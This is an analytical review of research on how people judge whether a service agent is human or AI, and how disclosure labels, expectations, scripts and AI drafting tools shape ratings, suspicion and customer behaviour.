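Participants distinguished humans from machines slightly better in their ratings than in their identity judgements. On a seven-point scale of humanness, they rated AI teammates 5.10 on average and human teammates 5.40, a small but reliable difference. They seem to have noticed something that made the AI teammates a little less convincing, but not enough to conclude that they were machines.

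### Counting humanlike behaviours

Software can measure speed and word use directly, but other behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a childhood, require interpretation. *Multi-turn evaluation of anthropomorphic behaviours in large language models* introduces AnthroBench, a tool that uses language models to check for 14 such behaviours. These fall into four groups: presenting oneself as a person, claiming to have a body, expressing inner states, and building a relationship with the user, for example through empathy.

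One language model plays the user in a five-turn conversation. Three other models then check each reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counts as present if at least two models find it. The software counts pronouns to detect the last behaviour, saying "I" or "me".

The researchers applied the tool to four leading models from 2024. All four had similar profiles, with relationship-building and first-person pronouns the most frequent behaviours. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply. Ratings of a single message would therefore miss much of the behaviour a customer sees over a whole chat.

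To test whether the counts predict people's perceptions, the researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to show the behaviours either often or rarely. Each of 1,101 people then talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes. On Godspeed anthropomorphism items, participants rated the version with frequent behaviours 4 out of 5 on average, and the other 3.25. The gap is 19% of the scale's range, almost twice the effect of the most humanlike design in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment.

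The researchers also asked people to describe the chatbot in a short paragraph, then used software to estimate how much better human pronouns would fit each description than "it". By this estimate, human pronouns were four times as likely as "it" in the typical description of the version with frequent behaviours, and three times as likely for the other version.

This study provides the clearest evidence of the group that ratings follow a measured count. But it compared two deliberately extreme versions, so we cannot tell which of the 14 behaviours made the difference, and smaller differences in the count may not predict ratings. The conversations were also about friendship, life coaching, careers and planning. An AI agent that tracks parcels has few occasions to mention a personal history, such as a childhood.

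### When humanlike behaviour lowers the rating

Testing such behaviours one at a time produced the opposite result. In *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write 2,240 short chats between a user and a chatbot. In most chats, the chatbot had instructions to show one companionship behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings, mentioning a sister or using terms of endearment. These behaviours are typical of companion apps, not customer service, though some chats were about plain factual questions.

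People read the chats and rated the chatbot on four Godspeed items. Companionship behaviours slightly lowered its human-likeness rating. The drop was not quite statistically significant among 628 Americans (p = 0.06), but it was clear in a second study of 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria.

Human-likeness ratings fell most consistently when the chatbot claimed a relationship with the user. In one chat, for example, a user asked whether a book about the Rosetta Stone was reliable, and the chatbot called him "my dear" while vouching for it. In the second study, ratings also fell when the chatbot said it was an AI.

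The conflict with AnthroBench may arise because its participants talked to the chatbot themselves, whereas these participants read somebody else's conversation, in which an endearment can easily sound insincere. The instructions may also have made the chatbot behave in ways that did not suit the chat. According to an automatic check, the chatbot validated the user in 57% of the comparison chats, where it had no instruction to do so, which makes the effect of validation hard to estimate.

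If fit explains the ratings, a count of humanlike behaviours will predict them only when the behaviours suit the conversation. Emma's apology for a lost parcel is appropriate, but most customers would find "my darling" out of place from a human representative too.

### Judging from the user's behaviour alone

We can also learn about the agent from the user's behaviour. *Towards Objective Evaluation of Socially-Situated Conversational Robots* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 69 Japanese university students, who each spent eight minutes telling a humanlike robot about the difficulties of the COVID-19 pandemic. The robot listened, asked questions and responded with sounds such as "mm-hm". Software controlled it in 20 conversations, and a hidden human operator spoke through it in the other 49.

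The researchers took 924 one-minute clips from the recordings and removed the robot's voice and image, leaving only the student. Five observers watched each clip and guessed whether the student was talking to a human or a system. They answered "human" 53% of the time when the partner was the operator and 33% of the time when it was the software. This gives a d′ of about 0.5, which means observers could tell the two apart from the students' behaviour alone, but only weakly.

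Observers tended to answer "human" when students spent more time talking (a correlation of 0.35) and used a larger number of different words (0.33). They tended to answer "system" when there were longer gaps between turns. Their guesses had little relation to how often the student laughed or used fillers and listening sounds. Observers judged only from the student's behaviour, so these correlations mainly measure how much they relied on each cue. Some of the cues must also have differed between human and system partners, because observers could tell the two apart to some extent.

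The students' own beliefs did not match the observers' guesses. Students whom observers judged to be talking to a human were more likely to say the robot had understood them (0.39), but less likely to think a person was operating it (−0.30). Their ratings of how humanlike the robot's reactions were were only weakly related to the guesses (0.19), and with 69 students that could be chance. The students' behaviour seems to have depended more on how well the conversation was going than on whether they thought a human was there.

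A company could take similar measurements from its calls without surveying customers. These measurements might show how easily customers talk to its AI agent, but they would be poor evidence of whether customers think it is human. Talking time and vocabulary also depend on the reason for the call. For example, a customer reading out an order number will use few different words with any listener.

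### Where judgements and measurements agree or reverse

The table compares how people reacted to a feature with what the feature really indicated.

| Measured feature | How people reacted | What it really indicated | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition in profiles | judged AI | AI | agrees |
| Conversational words in profiles | judged human | human | agrees |
| Conversational wording in team chats | judged human | AI | reversed |
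| Grammatical mistakes in profiles | judged AI | human | reversed |
| Words about family in profiles | judged human | neither | unrelated |
| High UTMOS score in speech | judged less human | AI | agrees |
| Fast speech with few pauses between clauses | judged more human | not tested | unknown |

People took conversational wording as a sign of a human writer in two studies, but they were right in only one. It indicated a human in the profiles that Jakesch and colleagues studied, and an AI in the chats that Yan and colleagues studied several years later. The settings differ, so the comparison is not exact, but developers have trained language models to chat since the earlier study. That would reverse what conversational wording indicates, while people still interpreted it the same way. Advice on how to spot an AI agent is likely to go out of date for similar reasons.

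Even where judgements follow measured features, the relationship is weak. In the study of profiles, the features predicted participants' judgements with 57.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right about 54% of the time. Some of the unexplained variation must be inconsistency, since the same person can judge the same text differently on two occasions. The rest may come from unmeasured features, such as a single odd sentence, and from what people believed before the conversation began.

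## How much do labels and expectations shape the ratings?

People's expectations may explain some of the variation in ratings that measured features don't. Researchers isolate the effect of expectations by keeping the agent the same and changing only what they tell people about it.

In most of these experiments, participants rated their satisfaction, their trust or the agent's intelligence, not how human the agent seemed. A label can lower any of those ratings without making the agent seem less human.

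### The same service from a bot or a person

Castelo, Boegershausen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Consumer Reactions to Service Bots*, compared ratings of service from humans and from "service bots", a term that covers chatbots and physical robots. In one experiment, customers of a Dutch coffee shop ordered from either a member of staff or Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper's customers rated their satisfaction and willingness to recommend the shop 8.8% lower, according to Science Says' *How to get people to like your chatbot*, a summary for marketers. But Pepper differs from a human server in much more than its label, so this result does not isolate the effect of expectations.

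In an online experiment, participants rated the service about 8.5% lower when the researchers told them a bot had served them. The University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* adds that the researchers told some participants their chatbot was human. People who thought they were dealing with a bot rated the service lower, whether or not they were.

In *Creating Customer Service Bots That People Don't Hate* (2023), Castelo and colleagues attribute the penalty to customers' belief that companies use bots to cut costs and raise profits at the customer's expense. An abstract of a talk on this research, ERIM's *Consumer reactions to automation*, adds that automation makes a company seem less warm. People in a separate study, described in the American Marketing Association's *The Disconnect Between Service Robots and Corporate Social Responsibility*, also took service robots as a sign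 of a profit motive. On this account, a customer who learns that Emma is software may rate her lower because the retailer seems stingy, while finding her just as humanlike as before.

A 20% discount removed the penalty. Customers who got the discount and were served by the bot gave ratings within 0.4% of those from customers served by a human at full price. Castelo and colleagues attribute this to the discount sharing the savings from automation with the customer. However, a discount would probably please customers of a human representative too, so this comparison alone does not show that the discount changed what people thought of the company's motives.

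The penalty for being labelled a bot reversed when the bot's service was clearly better. Participants who expected a bot to answer without delay, and then got instant answers, were up to 55% more satisfied than those who dealt with a slower human. The bot was also faster, so expectations alone don't explain the difference.

### Labels on older chatbots

Araujo tested a label and humanlike cues in the same experiment, so their effects can be compared. He gave 175 people three minutes to change the delivery address for a flower order by chat. Some used a chatbot called Emma, which wrote informally and had them start with "hello" and finish with "good bye". Others used ChatBotX, which wrote formally and had them type "start" and "quit". The instructions introduced the chatbot either simply as "a virtual agent" or as one that used artificial intelligence to hold conversations automatically.

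The AI label had no detectable overall effect on human-likeness ratings, and the estimate is precise enough that an effect much above half a point on the seven-point scale is unlikely. Emma's name and manner raised the ratings by 1.17 points.

The label did affect other ratings of ChatBotX. On ten-point scales, people who read that it used AI rated it 1.29 points lower for being likeable, sociable, friendly and personal, and 0.95 points lower for social presence. Emma's ratings did not change significantly. Araujo suggests that people relied on humanlike cues when the agent had them, and that without those cues the label made people more aware that they were dealing with a machine.

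Few people in 2018 had talked to anything like a current language model, so the label "artificial intelligence" probably raised different expectations then than it does now. Both introductions also said that the agent was virtual, so the AI label added little information.

De Cicco, Elmashhara and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of providing non-human identity cues about sales agents*, tested a larger difference, between a chatbot that disclosed what it was and one that did not. The chatbot was an older, rule-based kind that took pizza orders, and customers mostly answered it by pressing buttons. It performed equally well in every condition.

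In the first experiment, with 160 people, the chatbot's greeting either included the words "I am a chatbot" or left them out. Average trust in the company was 4.81 out of 7 with the disclosure and 5.26 without it. People's stated intention to buy hardly changed, but this doesn't show how disclosure affects actual purchases.

The second experiment, with 231 people, added a more sociable version of the chatbot, which used emojis, animated pictures, informal language and the customer's name. The table shows average trust in the company.

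| Chatbot | Not disclosed | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.35 | 4.23 |
| Sociable | 5.03 | 5.23 |

Disclosing that the chatbot was an AI lowered trust by more than a point when it was plain, but made no significant difference when it was sociable. De Cicco and colleagues conclude that companies can safely disclose an AI agent if they make it sociable enough. The sociable manner seems only to have offset the effect of disclosure, because without disclosure people trusted the sociable chatbot no more than the plain one.

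A third experiment, with 214 people, suggests that trust did not fall simply because people knew they were talking to a chatbot. Some participants read on a separate page before the chat that they were about to use a chatbot. Their trust averaged 5.25, compared with 5.26 for people who received no disclosure. Trust fell to 3.82 only when the chatbot disclosed its nature during the chat, with lines such as "I am a programmed textbot". Both disclosure groups had been told they were using a chatbot, so the reminders or their wording must have made the difference. Calling itself "a programmed textbot" also made the chatbot's manner colder, so the agent itself differed somewhat between the groups.

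De Cicco and colleagues attribute the drop to "speciesism", the belief that humans are superior to non-human agents. Disclosure during the chat lowered trust only among people who scored high on their speciesism scale. But the scale includes statements about preferring to deal with humans, so it may largely measure dislike of chatbots.

### Overselling and underselling a language model

The most detailed recent experiment on expectations comes from outside customer service. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 Americans each work with one of six language models, three GPT models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic. All the participants knew they were using AI.

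Each participant saw a landing page that introduced a model from the same family as the one they used, but not always the same model. The page gave the introduced model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff, scored its reasoning, speed and creativity from 1 to 4, and compared it with others in the family. The researchers paired every real model with every introduction in its family. Some people who used GPT-3.5 therefore read that they had GPT-5 (oversold), while some who used GPT-5 read that they had GPT-3.5 (undersold). The introduction matched the model for a third of participants.

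Participants then did three tasks with the model. They recreated a target image, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases from sets of letters, such as "Prolific Users Get Tired" for PUGT. They had to spend at least five minutes on each, and the best entry in each task won $10. The table shows their average ratings before they used the model.

| Introduction | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
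|---|---|---|
| Oversold | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Matched | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Undersold | 3.96 | 4.79 |

After the tasks, ratings fell in the oversold group and rose in the undersold group, but some of the gap between them remained. This gap persisted even though the oversold group had worse models on average, since the best model in a family cannot be oversold and the worst cannot be undersold. The introduction affected frequent chatbot users about as much as other participants.

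The paper is inconsistent about when participants gave their first ratings. The results section treats these ratings as reactions to the landing page, but the description of the procedure puts them before it. If they did come before it, the initial gap was due to chance differences between the groups, and we would expect it to shrink on a second measurement anyway. But chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one in intelligence ratings (p = 0.0009), so the description of the procedure is probably wrong.

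### How much did performance matter?

Morabito and colleagues had GPT-5 score the finished work. People produced better work with better models, but the introduction made no significant difference to its quality.

The quality of participants' work did not significantly predict how their opinions of the model changed. When their work scored one standard deviation higher, the change in the intelligence rating was only 0.11 standard deviations more favourable, and the change in the usefulness rating barely differed (−0.01). Whether people said the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor (0.50 for intelligence and 0.47 for usefulness), as was how much more confident they had become about doing the tasks with it (0.36 and 0.47).

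The researchers conclude that "users are still rating the pitch, not the product". They have good evidence that the pitch influences ratings, but weaker evidence that performance doesn't, because they tested whether performance predicted changes in the ratings and not the ratings themselves. A user who expected excellent work from GPT-5 and got it had no reason to change her rating, even if it closely matched the performance.

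Performance was also hard to measure. GPT-5's scores correlated only 0.30 with those of human judges, who agreed with each other no better. A measure this noisy will usually understate the effect of performance. Whether a model met someone's expectations is itself an opinion about the model, so it unsurprisingly correlates with their other opinions of it.

The introduction also changed how people used the model. In the phrase-writing task, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and their final entries were closer to the model's own wording. The undersold group worked with the model more collaboratively. A language model's replies depend on what the user types, so people with different expectations may get different replies from the same model, and these real differences could explain part of an expectation effect.

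### Warm thoughts before a plain answer

An agent can also raise expectations itself during the conversation. Many chatbots now show a few lines of "thinking" before they answer. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of these lines on 234 people who asked a chatbot for personal advice, rather than customer service, about a bad habit and about a difficult feeling.

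For five seconds before each answer, one group saw warm thoughts, such as ones about giving the user a safe and supportive environment. A second group saw thoughts about expert guidance and reliable evidence, and a third saw none. The chatbot then gave a short, practical suggestion, using the same model and instructions in all three groups.

Displaying warm thoughts made the chatbot seem warmer (4.71 out of 7, against 4.01 without visible thinking) and more emotionally responsive (49 out of 100, against 35), but did not significantly change how competent it seemed. Displaying expert thoughts raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72 out of 100.

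Some participants were disappointed by the answer. One had expected "a lot more empathetic and personalised answer" after reading the warm thoughts. Another, who had seen the expert thoughts, said the minimal reply did not match the effort shown. These complaints appear only in the written comments, and neither kind of thinking lowered any average rating compared with no thinking. The study did not measure expectations before the answer, so we don't know how many people were disappointed.

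The thoughts were also part of the chatbot's display and added a five-second wait. A participant who called the chatbot warm may have been describing the warm text she had just read. The study therefore tests the effects of expectation and design together.

### Assimilation and contrast

Expectations can affect ratings in two opposite ways. In assimilation, the rating moves towards what the person expected. In contrast, the person notices the gap between expectation and experience and exaggerates it, so the rating moves away from the expectation. A simple formula covers both:

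rating = experience + a × (expectation − experience)

Here "experience" is the rating a person would give without an expectation. If *a* is positive, the expectation pulls the rating towards it (assimilation), and if *a* is negative, it pushes the rating away (contrast). If *a* is zero, the expectation has no effect.

Suppose a customer with no expectations would rate Emma's handling of the lost parcel 4 out of 7. The table shows the ratings from one customer who expected a 6 and another who expected a 3.

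| Value of *a* | Expected 6 | Expected 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (assimilation) | 4.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 (no effect) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| −0.25 (contrast) | 3.5 | 4.25 | −0.75 |

With assimilation at 0.25, a quarter of the original three-point gap remains. The first customer is disappointed, since she expected a 6 and gave a 4.5, but her high expectation still raised her rating. Contrast requires the customer with higher expectations to give the lower rating, so a rating below what a customer expected is not evidence of contrast.

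By this test, Morabito and colleagues found assimilation, because the oversold group lowered its ratings but still ended above the undersold group. Castelo and colleagues' online result also fits assimilation if people expect worse service from a bot and then rate identical service lower.

Ratings should move toward expectations (assimilation) when the experience is ambiguous or close to what the person expected, because people then use their expectations to interpret it. Ratings should move away from expectations (contrast) when the agent clearly falls short or does much better than expected. For example, a customer can easily interpret a polite apology as warm, but can't interpret a missing refund that way. *When humanlike chatbots miss the mark in customer service interactions* (2021) summarises experiments in which humanlike chatbots lowered angry customers' satisfaction by raising unrealistic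 hopes of help.

One result from Morabito and colleagues does not fit this rule neatly. The oversold and undersold groups disagreed most about whether the model had met their expectations in the phrase-writing task, where quality was most a matter of taste. We would expect disappointment to be greatest where failure is easiest to see. But this task always came last, so disappointment may have built up over the session, and the oversold group actually had weaker models.

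Assimilation and contrast can also cancel out. If a label raises half of customers' ratings and lowers the other half's by the same amount, the average won't change. An average effect near zero therefore doesn't prove that nobody responded to the label.

### Are human-likeness ratings all framing?

The strongest version of the framing argument is that ratings depend on what people were told and hardly at all on the agent. The table compares the effects of labels and design as a share of the rating scale's range.

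| What changed | Study | What people rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | Araujo | human-likeness | about 0% |
| Humanlike name and language | Araujo | human-likeness | +20% |
| Disclosure | De Cicco and colleagues | social presence | −6% (not significant) |
| Sociable manner | De Cicco and colleagues | social presence | +32% |
| Disclosure in the greeting | De Cicco and colleagues | trust in the company | −8% |
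| Oversold instead of undersold, before use | Morabito and colleagues | intelligence | +11% |
| Warm thoughts instead of none | Cox and colleagues | warmth | +12% |

Only Araujo measured human-likeness separately, and his AI label had no overall effect on it. De Cicco and colleagues measured social presence, a similar quality, to check that their sociable chatbot seemed more sociable. In both studies, the chatbot's design changed these ratings far more than the label did. Morabito and colleagues asked whether the model seemed artificial or natural, but averaged the answer with answers to five questions about intelligence and related qualities. Castelo and colleagues' main outcome was satisfaction with the service.

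The evidence for expectation effects is therefore mostly about whether an agent seems good, clever or trustworthy. If customers are less satisfied with a company's AI agent than with its human representatives, the label may explain part of the gap, but the gap would not show that customers find the AI agent less humanlike.

Framing cannot fully explain human-likeness ratings either. In the AnthroBench study, participants gave higher ratings to the chatbot version with more humanlike behaviours, even though no label distinguished the two versions.

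Labels could still matter more for human-likeness than these two studies suggest. De Cicco and colleagues' result doesn't rule out that disclosure lowers social presence by as much as 14% of the scale. Their participants may also have guessed that the undisclosed chatbot was software, because they used buttons to interact with it. Araujo told everyone that the agent was virtual. No participant in either study was told that a human was replying. In the older meta-analyses, people who believed they had a human partner reported more social presence, though that finding is open to doubt.

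A better test would show everyone the same service conversation, written by a current language model, but tell half of them that Emma is a human representative and half that she is an AI agent. Everyone would then rate how human she seemed. A fixed transcript would keep people's expectations from changing Emma's replies, though readers might judge her differently from customers waiting for their own parcel.

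## Why are human representatives sometimes taken for machines?

Customers also mistake human representatives for machines. A customer who calls an AI agent a machine may simply have noticed what it is, but one who calls a person a machine must be basing that judgement on the person's behaviour, her own expectations, or both.

Participants mistook humans for machines in Lu and colleagues' retail chats and in the scam-call study, but in both cases researchers had asked for a judgement. In ordinary service nobody asks, so customers have to raise the question themselves.

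### Suspicion on a crisis helpline

The largest study of people who suspected, unprompted, that they were talking to a machine comes from outside customer service. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations from a crisis helpline in India between May 2024 and March 2025. Trained counsellors handled them all without AI assistance. In 1,157 conversations (1.5%), the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025.

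These figures count only suspicions that clients voiced, so more clients probably had doubts. When Kim and colleagues asked women who had texted with a nurse, 26% said they had been texting a chatbot. One helpline client silently assumed that the counsellor was a bot, then learned otherwise and apologised for having been rude. Shah and colleagues used a language model to find clients who voiced suspicions, and told it to ignore ambiguous questions such as "Are you real?" unless the client clearly meant AI.

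The model also searched for anything the counsellor did that might have prompted the suspicion. It found unanswered questions in 231 conversations, repetitive replies in 188, impersonal replies in 161 and long waits in 110, and some conversations had more than one of these. It found no clear trigger in 601 conversations, just over half. The table gives one trigger per conversation, depending on when the client first voiced the suspicion.

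| Apparent trigger | First quarter of the messages (446 clients) | Later (711 clients) |
|---|---|---|
| None clear | 61% | 46% |
| Unanswered questions | 12% | 22% |
| Repetitive replies | 10% | 18% |
| Long waits | 11% | 8% |
| Impersonal replies | 5% | 6% |

Early suspicions more often had no clear trigger, as we would expect if some clients arrived already wondering whether they would be talking to a bot. But a counsellor has also had less chance to repeat herself early in a conversation. The helpline also opens many conversations with automated messages. These are labelled, but some clients who asked about a bot may have been referring to them, and would have been right.

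The triggers are weak evidence of what made clients suspicious. People who labelled the same conversations often disagreed about the triggers, and the model agreed with people only slightly more than they agreed with each other. The researchers also looked for triggers only in conversations where a client was suspicious. If counsellors repeated themselves just as often in the other 74,620 conversations, repetition would not explain the suspicion.

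Listing unanswered questions as a trigger for suspicion has a further problem, because the unanswered question may have been "Are you an AI?" Counsellors sidestepped the client's suspicion in 133 of the 209 conversations with this trigger, but in only 49 of the other 948. In some conversations, the listed trigger may therefore have come after the suspicion.

In 975 conversations, the counsellor reassured the client, for example by saying that a real person was replying. Of these clients, 55% then seemed less suspicious and another 28% moved on. When counsellors steered back to the client's problem instead, 48% of clients moved on and 31% ended the conversation, compared with 3% of those who got reassurance. Shah and colleagues conclude that acknowledging the doubt works much better than steering back to the problem. That is plausible, but counsellors who ignored this question may have ignored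 others too, which may be why clients left.

### Call-centre workers accused of being AI

Call-centre workers describe similar suspicion from customers. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a Bloomberg report from June 2025, in which workers in Australia, Canada, Greece and the United States said callers had repeatedly taken them for AI. Jessica Lindsey answers American Express calls for the outsourcing company Concentrix. Her callers have already dealt with an automated system, and when she starts reading an approved script, they take her for another machine. Seth, also at Concentrix, said callers ask him about once a week whether he is an AI. One questioned him for around 20 minutes and even asked what type of fishing rod he used.

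These accounts show that the mistake happens, but not how often. If Seth took 40 calls a day, five days a week, one question a week would be 0.5% of his calls, slightly below the helpline's lowest figure.

Some callers who seem to accuse a representative of being a machine may not be judging who they are talking to. They may have been trying to get past a phone menu and still be shouting when a person picks up. Lindsey's callers shout "Speak to a representative!", which is also a common way to get past a menu. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI agents. More than half said they had tried to get around a chatbot, and 44% of those had resorted to shouting "human" or "person" on the phone.

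Workers try to prove that they are human. Landymore reports in *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI* that Lindsey coughs or giggles, but that this often makes matters worse. Sarah, who works in fraud prevention for the US government, interrupts callers who shout, because the AI systems she has encountered let people talk.

### Scripts and accent software

Many companies restrict what their representatives can say. Seth told Bloomberg that workers could lose their jobs for departing from the script. A researcher at an American trade union traces this practice to the 1990s, when new software let managers monitor staff closely. Landymore notes that such software can now automatically flag a wrong word or tone of voice. According to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026), Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses AI to score staff calls against more than 50 criteria.

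Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon required all its customer-service employees to use a tool that gives them a dialogue to follow. When the tool resolved a refund problem, its final message addressed the customer, not the employee. A representative who passed that message on would use the same words as an AI agent.

People who know that a human is replying can still find scripted replies mechanical. *Young People’s Satisfaction With and Perceived Impact of a Multichannel Mental Health* (Phua, Jan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some surveyed users of a British helpline compared volunteers who followed a script to a chatbot. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (LaForge, Teo and colleagues, 2026), one person interviewed about American crisis text lines complained of "a very copy paste response". These complaints are closer to low ratings of human-likeness than to judgements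 that the representative was a machine.

On the phone, software can also change a representative's voice. Teleperformance employs over 90,000 people in India, according to IBTimes UK's *Teleperformance uses AI to 'Neutralise' Indian Accents to Help Reduce Miscommunication*. It uses a program from the start-up Sanas to make Indian accents easier for foreign callers to understand. According to TechSpot, the program alters intonation, stress and pronunciation, then resynthesises the voice. Callers therefore hear a partly synthetic voice speaking a real person's words.

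Vonage, which sells similar accent software, concedes that its converted voices "may still sound slightly robotic". Critics cited by The Conversation object that accent software erases individual differences. None of these accounts measures whether callers become more suspicious. The software could also reduce suspicion if it makes representatives easier to understand and conversations smoother.

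### Replies drafted by AI

AI tools that suggest replies also make representatives write more alike. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied the introduction of such a tool among 5,179 customer-support workers. Its suggestions led less-skilled workers to communicate more like highly skilled ones, according to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review. Sherwood News reports that the workers' English also became more fluent. But communicating more like skilled colleagues doesn't necessarily make workers sound more like machines.

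Speed may be more of a problem. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 representatives and over 250,000 conversations. AI suggestions made the representatives reply 22% faster, and a language model rated their messages as more empathetic. But if a chatbot had just failed to help, customers who got very fast replies from a human suspected they were still talking to the bot. Slower replies improved their mood. The summary doesn't give how many customers voiced this suspicion, so the researchers may have inferred it from customers' mood. On the helpline, however, long waits sometimes appeared to trigger the suspicion, so the effect of timing again seems to depend on what people expect.

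The Indian helpline introduced its own drafting tool on 8 March 2025. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 counsellors who used it. Without being asked about it specifically, 21% said the drafts sounded robotic or like AI, and 16% mentioned clients questioning whether their counsellor was an AI. Some counsellors blamed instant replies, perfect grammar and formal phrasing. Of 20 counsellors interviewed, 14 said they used the tool less after clients had questioned them.

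Counsellors also removed expressions of empathy from 33% of the drafts they edited substantially and added them to only 7%.

A client who takes a counsellor for an AI can be partly right when software wrote every word of the message, even though a person chose to send it.

### Did clients or counsellors change?

The rise in suspicion on the helpline could reflect growing familiarity with AI. Clients who would once have attributed a formal, sympathetic sentence to a dull employee may now attribute it to ChatGPT. Suspicious clients were also younger than average, with 61% aged 18 to 24, compared with 53% of all clients whose age was known. Young people may have used chatbots more, although the study did not measure this.

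However, changes in the counsellors' work could also have caused the rise. Busier counsellors handle more chats at once, so they may reply later and rely more on stock phrases. New staff, revised scripts or different automated greetings could also have contributed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that workload and standard scripts may explain the triggers they found, but they do not track either over time. They also can't rule out that a few counsellors secretly used AI to write replies. If that became more common as chatbots spread, suspicion would have risen because more clients were receiving AI-written replies.

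The new drafting tool makes the last month of the study harder to interpret. The analysis excludes AI-assisted conversations, so once some counsellors started using the tool, the remaining conversations may have come from a different mix of counsellors. Some counsellors may also have picked up the tool's phrasing. Ending the comparison in February 2025 would avoid both problems.

Language models cannot explain every case. An anonymous Slashdot commenter recalls working without a script in a call centre around 2004 and being asked about once a month whether they were a real person. This is only one person's memory, but automated phone systems had already given callers a reason to be wary.

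### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could compare conversations in which people suspected the counsellor was a machine with others that the same counsellor handled in the same month. This would show whether repetition, slow replies or a heavy workload are associated with suspicion. They could then check whether suspicion rose over time among conversations that were similar on these factors. If it did, changes in these factors could not fully explain the increase.

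A cleaner test would use fixed transcripts. Researchers could take human representatives' chats from two different years, remove the dates, and ask people which ones involved an AI. Suppose readers in 2026 suspect 10% of the older chats and 20% of the newer ones. These readers bring the same expectations to both sets, so the representatives' or the customers' writing must have changed. If readers in 2027 then suspect 20% of the older chats, expectations must have changed, because the transcripts are the same.

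Companies could also test each explanation with real customers. In Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, the company gave representatives the AI tool on different dates, and *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that the timing was unrelated to their experience or previous speed. This let the researchers compare representatives who had the tool with those still waiting for it, while news about AI reached both groups' customers equally. A company could stagger the introduction of a new script in the same way.

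A company could test the effect of expectations by sending a random half of its customers to a chatbot first and the rest straight to a human representative. Customers whom the chatbot hadn't helped might be ruder, which could change how the representative replied, so researchers would need to measure the replies too. They should also ask every customer afterwards whether a human or a machine had replied. Including some chats handled entirely by an AI agent would let them separate customers' ability to tell humans from machines (sensitivity) from a general tendency to give one answer (response bias).

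## Do customers act differently when they believe the agent is a machine?

The American Express callers who shout at Jessica Lindsey do so because they mistake her for a machine. Companies have reason to care more about what customers do than about how they rate an agent, because a customer can think poorly of Emma and still let her reroute the parcel, or think well of her and hang up. Researchers have therefore changed what people know about an agent and recorded whether they buy, stay on the line, clear up misunderstandings or hand over work.

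### Sales calls with early and late disclosure

The best-known result is older than current language models. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a human worker or an AI agent. The calls were highly structured, so neither the workers nor the AI had much room to improvise. Some of the workers were proficient and others were inexperienced.

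The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), an announcement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Some of those who talked to the AI agent never learned that it was an AI. Others learned at the start of the call, after the conversation, or only after buying something.

Customers who didn't know the agent was a machine bought from it as often as from proficient workers, and four times as often as from inexperienced ones. Telling customers this before the conversation cut the agent's sales by 79.7%, to about a fifth of their former level, which is roughly what an inexperienced worker achieved (0.2 × 4 = 0.8).

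Disclosure also made the calls much shorter. Luo and colleagues attribute both effects to a prejudice against machines. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt and thought the agent less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the same agent had performed as well as proficient workers when customers didn't know. The short calls may have caused some of those low opinions, because a customer in a hurry gives the agent little chance to show any knowledge. The fall in sales remained when the researchers took hang-ups into account, but that adjustment doesn't cover any customers who stayed on the line and stopped listening.

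The penalty was smaller when the disclosure came late and when customers had used AI before. The effect of late disclosure is weak evidence about whether customers accept AI agents, since a customer who learns after buying that the agent is a machine can no longer use that fact in her decision. The effect of experience suggests that the penalty has shrunk since 2019, because far more people now use AI. However, people who had already tried AI in 2019 may have liked it more to begin with.

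The penalty was probably unusually large because these customers had not asked for the call and lost nothing by ending it. Hearing early on that the caller was a machine gave them a reason to stop listening. A customer trying to find a missing parcel needs help, so they have more reason to continue even if a machine answers.

### The same disclosure to truck drivers

A later field experiment with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads, found a much smaller effect (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026, *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*). A voice bot phoned 11,000 drivers, asked whether they still drove a certain route and offered them a load. The drivers are closer to suppliers than to customers. The experiment took place in 2022 or earlier, and the bot seems to have followed a fixed script, judging by the sample calls.

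The bot introduced itself as an AI in some calls, used fillers and interjections such as "um" and "mm-hmm" in others, and did both in one version. The table shows how results changed, in percentage points, compared with a call that had neither, using figures from Xu and colleagues' online appendix.

| Version of the call | Drivers who responded | Drivers who intended to take the load |
|---|---|---|
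| Disclosure | −11 | +1 (not significant) |
| Fillers and interjections | +7 | +13 |
| Disclosure, fillers and interjections | +2 (not significant) | +15 |

Disclosure led some drivers to stop responding, but it did not reduce the share who intended to take the load. The estimate makes a fall of more than about 2.5 percentage points, from roughly 35%, unlikely. Most of the drivers who dropped out would apparently have turned the load down anyway.

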